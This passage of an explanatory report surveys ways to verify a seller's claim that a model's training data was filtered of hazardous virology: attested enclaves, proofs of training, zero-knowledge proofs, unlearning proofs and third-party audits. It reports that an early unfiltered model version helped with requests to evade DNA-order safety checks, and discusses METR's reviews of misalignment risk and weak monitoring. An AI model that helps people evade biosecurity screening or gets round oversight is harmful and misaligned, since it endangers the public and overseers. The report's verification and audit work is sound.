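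Researchers have broken the protections of commercial enclaves several times. Shavit notes that hardware security specialists generally believe a person with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation, so his plan includes inspections for tampering. Atlas excludes physical attacks from its guarantees. A seller that trains in its own building has physical access to its chips and could tamper with them, while one that rents chips from a large cloud company would need that company's help.

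The buyer also has to trust the filter's code. A measurement identifies a program without describing what it does, so a "virology filter" that lets everything through would still have a valid measurement, and somebody has to read the code to rule this out. Laminator allows an outside body to certify what a program with a given measurement does, so a seller that doesn't want to publish its filter could show it to a single reviewer.

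Verifying that the records are complete is harder. If the seller fine-tunes the model after the attested run, the hash changes and the firm will notice. But if the seller started from somebody else's model, its records may not cover that model's training. Spoczynski and colleagues expect their log to expose inputs that a developer fails to declare, though it can only do so for steps that ran under their system. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) argue that enclaves alone can't settle disputes about which data a developer used, and propose adding cryptographic proofs.

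### An attested filter can still miss things

Even if the chip is sound and complete records show that the filter processed every document before training, the filter may still have let hazardous papers through, as any real filter will to some extent. Duddu and colleagues state that attestation guarantees which computation took place, not that it was correct.

The usual reply is that attestation turns a vague promise into a specific one that the seller can be punished for breaking. In CoSAI's version of this argument, buyers decide whose signatures to trust and can stop trusting a signer that turns out to have made a false claim. A seller that has signed the hashes of its filter and dataset can't later claim it used different ones. The signatures would also make the warranties described earlier much easier to enforce.

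A signed statement that the seller filtered its training data is good protection against dishonest or careless sellers. It helps less with an honest seller whose filter is weak, because the statement remains true however much the filter missed. To have something to enforce in that case, the buyer also needs a signed statement of the filter's error rate. Laminator can already attest a small classifier's accuracy on a test set, and a filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* is partly a classifier. Someone other than the seller would have to choose and label the test documents, because the seller could pick ones its filter was sure to catch.

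## Cryptographic commitments and proofs of training

A signed record of training is only as trustworthy as the signer or the chip behind it. A verifier could instead check the training by repeating parts of it. For this to work, the developer must publish commitments during training, which are fingerprints (such as hashes) that fix its data and checkpoints without revealing them. Afterwards, the developer gives the verifier the full training transcript, and the verifier reruns some stretches and compares the results with the committed checkpoints.

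A developer has to make its commitments before it learns of an audit, because otherwise it can change what it hands over. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a trusted auditor can't produce a robust audit if the parties alter their inputs, deliberately or by accident.

A specialist trusted by both sides is a more likely verifier than the biotech firm, which would rarely take the role itself. In the simplest version, the verifier sees all of the seller's data and weights and needs hardware similar to the seller's.

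### What a proof has to achieve

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define a Proof-of-Training-Data as a protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. The developer reports a dataset and supplies a transcript, and the verifier accepts or rejects it. The protocol has to meet two conditions:

P(verifier accepts an honest transcript) ≥ 1 − δ₁

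P(verifier rejects a transcript with a false dataset) ≥ 1 − δ₂

Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below one half. A small δ₁ limits false alarms, and a small δ₂ limits successful lies. The requirement on δ₂ is very demanding because it must hold against every forgery a developer could feasibly compute.

A verifier could come close to meeting Choi and colleagues' definition by repeating the whole training run, but a government that checked every model this way would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. Choi and colleagues therefore look for checks that need less computing, but they call their tools heuristic and don't claim to meet the definition.

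Their work builds on Proof-of-Learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 to settle who owns a model. Whoever trained the model has its intermediate checkpoints, which a thief who copied only the final weights lacks. Proof-of-Learning only has to withstand forgers who use less computation than the original training did, since a thief gains nothing by using more. A seller hiding part of its data is harder to guard against, because it has already done the training. Researchers have since found ways to forge Proof-of-Learning records.

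*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a public trust that would license training data to companies and use Proof-of-Learning to confirm that they had used no other data, a problem close to the firm's. The trust would first test whether the initial weights look random, because the developer could otherwise have started from a model trained on other data. It would then choose some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training between them and reject the record if the results differed too much. Jia and colleagues had suggested repeating the stretches where the weights changed most, but Chan and colleagues note that no method of choosing which stretches to repeat has a formal guarantee.

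### Three checks on a transcript

The most reliable of the tools that Choi and colleagues describe is re-running a segment, the stretch of training between two saved checkpoints. The verifier starts from checkpoint W₀, trains on the data that the developer reports for that segment, and gets new weights Ŵ₁. These should be close to the developer's next checkpoint, W₁. They won't match exactly, because small differences in how chips do arithmetic add up. The verifier therefore measures

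error = ‖Ŵ₁ − W₁‖ / average of ‖Ŵ₁ − W₀‖ and ‖W₁ − W₀‖

The error is the gap between the re-run result and the original, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. A stricter limit on the error lets fewer forgeries through but produces more false alarms. Re-running a segment takes as much compute as training it did, so a verifier can re-run only a few.

The second check is cheap enough to use on every segment. It depends on a model's tendency to predict a text unusually well just after training on it. The memorisation score of a text d at checkpoint W is

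M(d, W) = average loss of W on unseen texts − loss of W on d

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the transcript places a text in the seventh segment, its score should jump at the seventh checkpoint and then slowly fade. Membership inference by outsiders relies on the same effect, but an outsider usually has only the final checkpoint, by which time most of the jump has gone.

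The third check makes it hard for a developer to start with finished weights and look for a more respectable dataset that seems to lead to them. Before training, the developer computes a seed from the whole dataset:

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r )

Here H is a hash function, ∘ joins strings end to end, and r is a number the developer picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training texts. Changing one character of one document produces an entirely different order, which would no longer fit the memorisation pattern in the checkpoints, so the developer has to choose its dataset before training starts.

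The seed can't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from feedback on its own outputs, because those outputs don't exist when training starts. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning in the later training of commercial assistants, so the firm would need other evidence about that stage.

### Tests on GPT-2 and Pythia

Choi and colleagues trained the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an older language model, on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments. In honest runs, the average memorisation score for each segment's data rose most at the checkpoint right after that segment. The Pythia models showed the same pattern, more clearly at 1 billion weights than at 70 million. The clearer pattern in the larger model is encouraging for commercial models, which are much larger still, but the effect seemed to weaken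 near the end of training, when the updates get smaller.

The researchers then simulated dishonest transcripts. The checks exposed one spliced together from two training runs and another with invented checkpoints. They also flagged segments where the developer had skipped as little as 5 percent of the declared data.

The firm is worried about undeclared data, which is harder to detect. The memorisation check can't find it because the verifier can't score texts it doesn't have. In experiments, Choi and colleagues added either 50 percent more web text or 5 percent computer code to a single segment. The weights moved noticeably further than usual in that segment, and re-running it confirmed that the reported data could not have produced the checkpoint. But they acknowledge that their methods would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments.

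They put the cost of their new checks at 1.3 percent of the original training run. The verifier samples 1 percent of the texts, and the checks need about four loss calculations for each one. Each calculation takes about a third of the computing needed to train on the text, so the total is

4 × 0.01 × 1/3 ≈ 0.013

The figure excludes re-running, the only check that can confirm an addition. Even without re-running, checking a $10 million training run would cost about $130,000 in computing.

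### The odds of finding a small addition

Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments, the developer used undeclared virology in five of them, and the verifier re-runs ten at random. Each altered segment has a 1 percent chance of being among the ten. The chance that all five escape is about

(1 − 10/1,000)⁵ ≈ 0.95

so the verifier has only about a 5 percent chance of re-running even one of them. To raise that to 95 percent it would have to re-run about 450 segments, because (1 − 450/1,000)⁵ ≈ 0.05. That means repeating almost half of the training.

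A verifier can do better than this if an addition is large enough to move the weights unusually far, because the verifier then knows where to look. Random checks also work well if the undeclared text is spread through most of the training, because almost any segment would contain some. The odds are poor when the addition is small and limited to a few places, and hazardous material could easily take that form. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with about 300 million tokens of biothreat text, which would fit inside one segment of the GPT-2 run (about 490 million tokens).

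A training transcript can be false by accident. A developer might add a specialised biology dataset late in training and forget both to filter it and to declare it. The transcript would then be false in only a few segments, and a verifier who re-ran ten segments would probably accept it.

### A fingerprint at every step

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) move most of the checking onto the developer's own machines and do it during training. They aim to make machine-learning research easier to trust, but their system also applies to claims about excluded data.

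At each training step, the system records a fingerprint of the weights before and after the update, along with hashes of the data and the optimizer's state (the running values used to compute the next update). To fingerprint the weights quickly, it multiplies each block of them by a fixed set of vectors and hashes the result. Some changes to the weights would not change this fingerprint, but Liu and Sharma prove that any such change must involve many weights at once, which makes it easier to catch in other ways.

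Once the step is on record, a random draw decides whether the system replays it from the saved state, so the developer can't know in advance which steps will be checked. In the main tests, the system replayed 1 percent of steps. As in Atlas, hashes link the records into a chain, and the finished chain is the certificate. A verifier can check it on one ordinary processor without repeating any training.

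If k steps are false, the chance that the system replays at least one of them is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

The chance of detection is about 5 percent for five undeclared steps and about 95 percent for 300. The attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models took up to 10,000 steps, and the system would almost certainly detect an undeclared run of that length, but it is much less likely to catch a handful of undeclared steps.

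Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection once the amount of altered data is large enough to matter. They take that threshold from research on data poisoning, in which someone plants bad examples to change a model's behaviour. Nobody has established how much undeclared virology data a model needs to learn something dangerous, so the threshold may not suit the firm's question.

The team tested models of 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory. These figures come from models split across two chips. Such chips already lose some time exchanging data, so part of the extra work adds no training time. The overhead may be higher on a single busy chip.

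What the certificate can establish depends on how much the developer discloses:

| What the developer discloses | What the certificate can establish |
|---|---|
| Training data, method and weights | Which data the developer used, and that a given text was not in it |
| Weights only | That a given text was not in the training data |
| Paid interface only | Nothing |

The middle row is the most interesting for the firm because a seller could keep its dataset private, publish the weights and certificate, and let a buyer ask whether a particular virology paper was in the training data. Membership inference can barely determine this for a single document.

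All of this depends on a small program that runs on the developer's own machine and signs the records. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer can't forge its behaviour, extract its code or alter it unnoticed. These are strong assumptions when a dishonest seller has full control of the computer and plenty of time. The design also allows cryptographic proof in place of these assumptions, but Liu and Sharma used the disguised program because it is faster, so the 1.19 figure applies to the weaker version. Like other records of a seller's own training, the certificate doesn't cover any base model that somebody else trained.

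### Proving the calculation without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody carried out a computation as stated and reveals nothing else about it. In principle it could cover every step of training, so the verifier wouldn't have to sample steps, and the seller could keep its data and weights secret.

To produce a proof of training, the developer first rewrites the training calculation as a very large set of equations in whole numbers. It commits to all the values in them, including the weights, the data and every intermediate result, and then answers random challenges about those values. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain the main techniques in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and each entry of the resulting matrix is a long sum. The sumcheck method verifies a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, so a sum of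 about a billion terms takes only 30 rounds. In each round the verifier picks a random number, and the developer's reply must be consistent with its earlier ones. A false sum passes only if the random numbers happen to hide the error, which practically never happens because they are drawn from such a large range.

For functions in a language model that aren't simple arithmetic, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table of correct pairs.

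Checking such a proof takes seconds or less, but producing it is slow. An early system, *zkDL* (2023), could prove one update to a network of 10 million weights in less than a second. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites about 15 minutes per update for Kaizen, a 2024 system, on an image-recognition network.

For language models, researchers have mostly focused on fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved single fine-tuning steps on models with up to 13 billion weights. Akgül and colleagues' system combines the proofs for individual steps into one proof of about 4 to 6 megabytes for the whole run, and links it to a commitment to the dataset.

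| Work | What it proves | Model size (weights) | Time to produce | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | One training update | 10 million | Under 1 second | Not given |
| Liao and colleagues | One fine-tuning step on one text | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds | Under 4 seconds |
| Akgül and colleagues | One fine-tuning step | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds | Under 0.2 seconds for the final proof |
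| Liang and colleagues | A model's score on 512 tokens | 1.1 to 13 billion | 41 to 131 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds |

These times come from different hardware and security settings, so they don't give a fair ranking. The figures from Akgül and colleagues look best for fine-tuning, but are hard to interpret without a model size.

Liao and colleagues needed another 156 to 554 seconds to make the commitments, which took up 136 to 233 megabytes. At 249 seconds a step, proving a modest fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take almost three days, not counting the commitments, and the model would have learned from only 1,000 texts.

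Xia and colleagues estimate that proving one of these steps takes about a thousand times as long as running it. If the same ratio held for pretraining, proving a one-month run would take more than 80 years on the same hardware. Proving is slow partly because AI chips are built for fast, low-precision arithmetic, while the proofs need exact arithmetic on very large numbers. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion weights, these values and the related computation need about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total, and they fit on one chip only because the system handles the layers one at a time.

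Faster hardware may help, but only three of the twenty accelerator designs that Xia and colleagues reviewed came with a test on a machine-learning model, and none of those models was a language model. Liu and Sharma cite a 2026 paper by Pierre Peigné and colleagues arguing that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training is possible, but they describe it as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware. For now, a firm might reasonably ask for a proof of a short fine-tuning run, but that proof would not show what the model learned in pretraining.

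*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs hide the data and the weights but not the training procedure, because the verifier has to know which procedure the proof is about. Many developers treat that procedure as a trade secret.

### A proof about the finished model

In Liang and colleagues' system, the developer proves how well a finished checkpoint predicts certain texts, which avoids the work of proving how the model was trained. An auditor chooses the texts only after the developer has committed to the checkpoint, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The work needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long the training took.

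Despite the phrase "proof of training" in the title, this method proves nothing about which data the developer used. It is closer to a question test in which the seller can't swap the model. It would still help a customer who has only a paid interface, since the seller could prove a low score on virology texts without releasing its weights. However, the developer sees the texts, so an auditor would have to avoid sensitive ones. The times in the table cover only the model's main operations, so a complete proof would take somewhat longer.

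### Proofs of unlearning

If the seller removed virology from a model after training it, the buyer needs evidence about the removal as well. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, designed a system for people who ask a company to delete their data. The company has to supply three proofs:

- a proof of training, which shows that the model came from a committed dataset through an agreed procedure
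- a proof of unlearning, which shows that the company then ran an agreed unlearning procedure
- a proof of non-membership, which shows that a particular record is no longer in the dataset

The system also checks each later update, so the company can't put a deleted record back.

Eisenhofer and colleagues prove that the procedure ran, because inspecting the finished model can't show whether a given data point was used in training. They rely on an argument by Anvith Thudi and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that training with or without a data point can lead to the same weights, because other data points in the dataset can have nearly the same combined effect. A training log can therefore be consistent with more than one dataset. If a seller produces a log that contains no virology and leads to the right weights, it shows only that the model could have been trained that way.

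Choi and colleagues compute the seed from the dataset to address this problem. The seed fixes the data order in advance, so a substitute dataset would come with a different order, and the checkpoints wouldn't fit it. This seems a good answer, though part of their argument is informal. They give reasons to think that a developer couldn't find suitable initial weights for a false record, but they leave open exactly which conditions this requires.

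The experiments covered linear regression, logistic regression and simple neural networks, all far smaller than a language model. Proving the unlearning added little to the work of proving the training, but proving the training is itself infeasible for a large language model.

A bigger problem for the firm is that the proof shows only that the procedure was run, which doesn't guarantee that it worked. One of the three methods that Eisenhofer and colleagues implemented subtracts the updates that came directly from the deleted record but leaves the record's influence on later updates. Similarly, a seller could prove that it had run RMU on its model, and brief fine-tuning might still restore the model's knowledge of virology.

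Duplicates are also a problem because the system gives each record its own identifier, so a second copy of the same paper from another source counts as a different record. Eisenhofer and colleagues treat such copies as out of scope. That is reasonable for personal data, where two people may honestly submit similar records. But a scientific paper may appear on many websites, and a proof that one copy is absent does not cover the others.

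### What a perfect proof leaves open

Even if the seller could easily prove every step of its training, the buyer would still have to find out whether the dataset that produced the model contained dangerous virology.

Searching for particular papers only partly solves the problem. Training Witnesses matches exact runs of tokens, set to a length of 32 in the sample code. A translation or thorough paraphrase of a paper would share few or no such runs with the original, so the search could miss the paper even if the model had learned everything in it.

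Otherwise somebody has to judge the committed data as a whole. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* describes how a developer could answer an auditor's questions about a private dataset and prove that the answers were computed correctly. For instance, the auditor could ask how many documents contain certain terms without having to take the developer's word for the number. But somebody still has to choose the terms and decide which of those documents are dangerous. With trillions of tokens, they would have to rely on a filter, and the proof doesn't make the filter more accurate.

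Customers of a paid interface also need to know that the proof is about the model they are using. In 2023, Chan and colleagues saw little that anyone could do about this if only the developer held the weights. The prospects are better now because proving that a committed model produced a particular answer has become much faster. Xia and colleagues list one company's report of 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights on a single chip. An earlier system managed about 2.5 tokens per second for a model less than half that size.

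As with signed records, a developer can't add commitments to a training run that is already over. A developer that kept its checkpoints and data order can still provide some evidence. Pythia's developers had published both, so Choi and colleagues could run their memorisation check on those models long after training. But unless the data itself determined the order, such a record offers little protection against the problem that Thudi and colleagues described. The firm can ask its seller to make commitments during the next training run, but they won't help it judge the model now on sale.

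## Third-party audits

A seller that refuses to show its training data to buyers may still show it to an auditor. The auditor can examine a model that is already on sale, using whatever records the seller kept, and tell the buyer what it found without revealing the seller's secrets. The buyer never sees most of the evidence, so it has to trust the auditor's skill and independence.

Brundage and colleagues describe how developers can safely share secrets with auditors, who sign confidentiality agreements and may have to work at the developer's offices or on monitored computers. Companies planning a merger already do something similar when they let a "clean team" read confidential files and keep that team out of decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Auditors can also interview staff. An engineer might remember that the virology filter was off for a week, which is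 unlikely to appear in a model card.

The buyer usually sees only part of the auditor's report. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full version to the audited company's board, its senior executives and sometimes regulators. The company could then publish a summary, which the auditor would confirm is fair. They want every report to list what the auditor left out and why, including any refusal of access. The buyer should read that list first. If it shows that the auditor didn't examine the training data, the report can't support a claim that the data was filtered.

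### Four levels of assurance

Audits vary greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Answers from several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; a little non-public information | Most of what the company says, including its statements about training |
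| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Output probabilities, internal documents, sample logs, staff across the company | That the sampled areas are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Years | Weights, detailed logs, computing records, any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Training data, hardware, unannounced inspections | That the hardware supply chain and cryptographic tools are sound |

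An AAL-1 audit is a poor basis for a claim about training data, because the auditor would have little means of checking the seller's written statement that it had filtered the data. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare the seller's filtering policy with what staff did in the areas the auditor sampled. That should expose a careless seller, but Brundage and colleagues say that audits at this level can still miss undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud.

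AAL-3 is the lowest level that could properly support the claim, because the auditor may examine anything and can use records such as proofs of training. Only the description of AAL-4 explicitly mentions inspecting the training data. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

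However, the higher levels are meant for judging a whole company, and the firm is asking about only one model. A seller could let an auditor search one dataset without agreeing to years of monitoring. The auditor would have to trust that the seller had trained the model on that dataset, but could still learn far more about the filter than from an AAL-1 audit.

Even the lowest level of audit is expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, and higher levels cost several million dollars a year. A forty-person software firm won't pay $300,000 to check a supplier. The seller can spread the cost over all its customers, which is one reason sellers usually choose and pay the auditor.

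### Searching a private dataset without copying it

EleutherAI and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for analysing private data, have tried letting an outsider search a training set without seeing it. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes the procedure:

1. The evaluator receives mock data with the same structure as the real data but none of its content.
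2. The evaluator writes a search program and tests it on the mock data.
3. The data's owner reads the program and either approves it or asks for changes.
4. The owner runs the program on the real data, checks the results and releases them.

EleutherAI hosted more than 200,000 documents, mostly ordinary web text. Some came from a UK AI Security Institute collection with many mentions of three biological agents, which stood in for more dangerous ones. The evaluator searched for each agent by keyword. Precision is the share of returned documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search returned.

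| Search term | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis (a soil bacterium) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| RSV (a common respiratory virus) | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| influenza | 0.21 | 0.57 |

EleutherAI says that the search only had to establish whether the data contained each agent at all. Modest recall can be enough for that. If a dataset holds three relevant documents and the search has a 57 percent chance of finding each one, the chance of missing all three is

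(1 − 0.57)³ ≈ 0.08

This is a little optimistic because it assumes that the misses are independent. Many of the documents the search missed were pages about products and reagents, so a search that misses one such page will probably miss others.

A yes-or-no answer is also less useful for "dangerous virology", because any large collection of web text will mention influenza, nearly always harmlessly. About four in five documents returned by the influenza search were incorrect matches, so somebody has to read the results to find the dangerous ones. In the demonstration, only EleutherAI could do that because it owned the data, and the evaluator received a summary. In an audit of a commercial seller, the seller itself would decide which results counted.

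The team could calculate recall because it knew which documents the searches should find. Nobody knows that for a commercial training set, so EleutherAI advises evaluators to measure how well their search works before using it on private data. The evaluator also couldn't confirm that the owner had run the approved program on the promised data, a problem both organisations leave for future work. A commitment to the dataset, made before training, would help.

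Even so, this is a working example of an outsider examining training data for hazardous content, the only one among the audits discussed here. The trial used a very small dataset and didn't test any developer's claim to have filtered or removed something. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried the same software inside protected chips, but so far only on small systems that aren't in commercial use.

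### Testing versions without safeguards

An auditor can also get versions of a model that no customer can buy. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of OpenAI's latest flagship model, all built on the same checkpoint. Some had the full safeguards that customers get. One had its biological filters switched off, and another, which OpenAI has not released, had no biological safeguards.

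The version with its filters off scored about 61 percent on a hard test of practical virology, against a human expert baseline of 21.6 percent. Four versions with different safeguards all scored between about 59 and 62 percent. SecureBio left refused questions out of these scores, so the safeguards affected whether the model answered but hardly changed its accuracy when it did. If a seller claimed that such a model had no dangerous virology knowledge because it refuses virology questions, an audit like this would show that the knowledge was only suppressed.

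SecureBio also found that, with the filters off, an early version refused only 2.1 percent of requests for help evading the safety checks on DNA orders, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards refused every request throughout.

SecureBio got access to the model on October 26, 2026, gave OpenAI its first findings four days later, and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. This looks roughly like an AAL-1 audit in length and access. SecureBio tested the model's behaviour and did not examine its training data or any claim that hazardous knowledge had been removed.

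### What withheld evidence does to a conclusion

The best public record of how secrecy affects an outside review comes from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models. Its reviews of Anthropic concern misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) and the use of AI to speed up AI research, so they provide no evidence about weapons knowledge. But secrecy could cause the same problems in a review of a virology filter.

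In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Examples Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

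The withheld evidence did not change the overall conclusion, but it weakened one of the reasons for it. A customer reading only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much. A seller could create the same false impression by publishing its filter's average error rate and withholding the list of papers it missed.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact that review and did neither. It did redact a larger study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.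 Anthropic said this information was confidential and could help other developers move faster.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of how much a public version can leave out. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used the private figures to calculate 1.97 for one indicator. The public statement was accurate but gave readers little idea of how close the number was to 2.

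*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes improved terms for METR that Anthropic announced on October 15. Six METR staff get nearly the same access to internal tools as the company's risk team, and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. Readers may still not see everything, since Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the November study.

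### Government tests of open-weight models

Anyone can test an open-weight model without the developer's help, and governments now do so regularly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has evaluated several Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published 22 days after the model's release, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Its cyber abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In its online summary, CAISI (2026) adds that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop software exploits.

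CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the best US models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

Testing a model is harder before its weights are available. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, using a small set of benchmarks. TechInformed reports that the way the model was hosted limited which tests UK AISI and CAISI could run, and that their overall capability estimate relied on a single benchmark. Moonshot released the weights afterwards.

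These evaluations give a buyer independent evidence about models whose developers may never hire an auditor. They mostly measure capabilities and safeguards, so they don't establish what was in the training data. They also may not cover the hazard that worries the buyer. CAISI tested the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking on cyber, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics, but a general science score is weak evidence of what a model knows about dangerous virology. The House Homeland Security Committee also warns that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

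The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Examined training data? | Tested behaviour? | Tested a claim of absence or removal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of EleutherAI's private dataset | Yes | No | No |
| SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra | No | Yes | No |
| METR's October review of Anthropic | No | No, it assessed Anthropic's own evidence | No |
| CAISI's tests of Chinese models | No | Yes | No |

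The last column is the most discouraging for the biotech firm because none of these cases combined a search of the training data with tests of the model trained on it. An auditor would need both to check a claim like the seller's.

Government buyers may get more help. According to NIST, CAISI has agreed to support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI through the government platform USAi. CAISI has also signed a research agreement with OpenMined, but neither agreement guarantees that anyone will search a seller's training data.

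### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). They promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more critical, describing the terms as an invitation to the companies to police themselves.

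The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the dates that the companies agreed in December:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

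A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. Stan points out that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work. Kanchwala (2026) says in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules. A company that misses a deadline therefore presumably faces embarrassment but no penalty under the accord.

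These auditors may not look at hazardous knowledge at all. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement about planned controls meant to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". An auditor could check those controls thoroughly without examining what a virology filter removed.

The accord's six signatories do not include Microsoft, Amazon, IBM or Mistral, nor do they include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba or Z.ai, which make many of the leading open-weight models. The small company selling the biotech firm its laboratory assistant almost certainly isn't covered either. If that company built its product on a signatory's model, the biotech firm might learn something about the base model from an audit of the signatory, but nothing about the seller's own training.

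### Who pays the auditor

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assessments. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise with audits of completely different quality. Her business would benefit from stricter requirements, as Fortune discloses at the top of the article, but the criticism is fair. For example, an auditor that helped design a virology filter shouldn't judge it.

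Brundage and colleagues want similar rules, including public disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They aren't entirely disinterested either, since the group includes people from METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which test or certify products. But their proposals come largely from older industries such as financial auditing, where letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems.

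The usual safeguard is that an auditor's pay must not depend on the audit's result. Brundage and colleagues think this isn't enough, because an auditor may soften its findings in the hope of being hired again. In other fields, a common rule is that no client should provide more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's income. That rule may be impossible to follow in frontier AI, where there are few clients, so Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into other ways to pay auditors.

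METR takes no payment from Anthropic, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, though Bot Mutiny reports that METR accepts free use of Anthropic's models for its work. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR still isn't independent. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

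METR's published findings partly answer the concern that auditors are captive to developers. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. In July, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low but judged that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A captive auditor would probably have been gentler. Gyges is right, though, that auditors depend on developers for access, and a good record doesn't oblige a developer to keep inviting the auditor back.

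A government evaluator does not need the developer's funding or, for open-weight models, its permission to run tests. But a US agency that assesses Chinese competitors has its own loyalties, so a buyer should examine its methods as closely as any other evaluator's.

### Narrow scope, old reports and secret results

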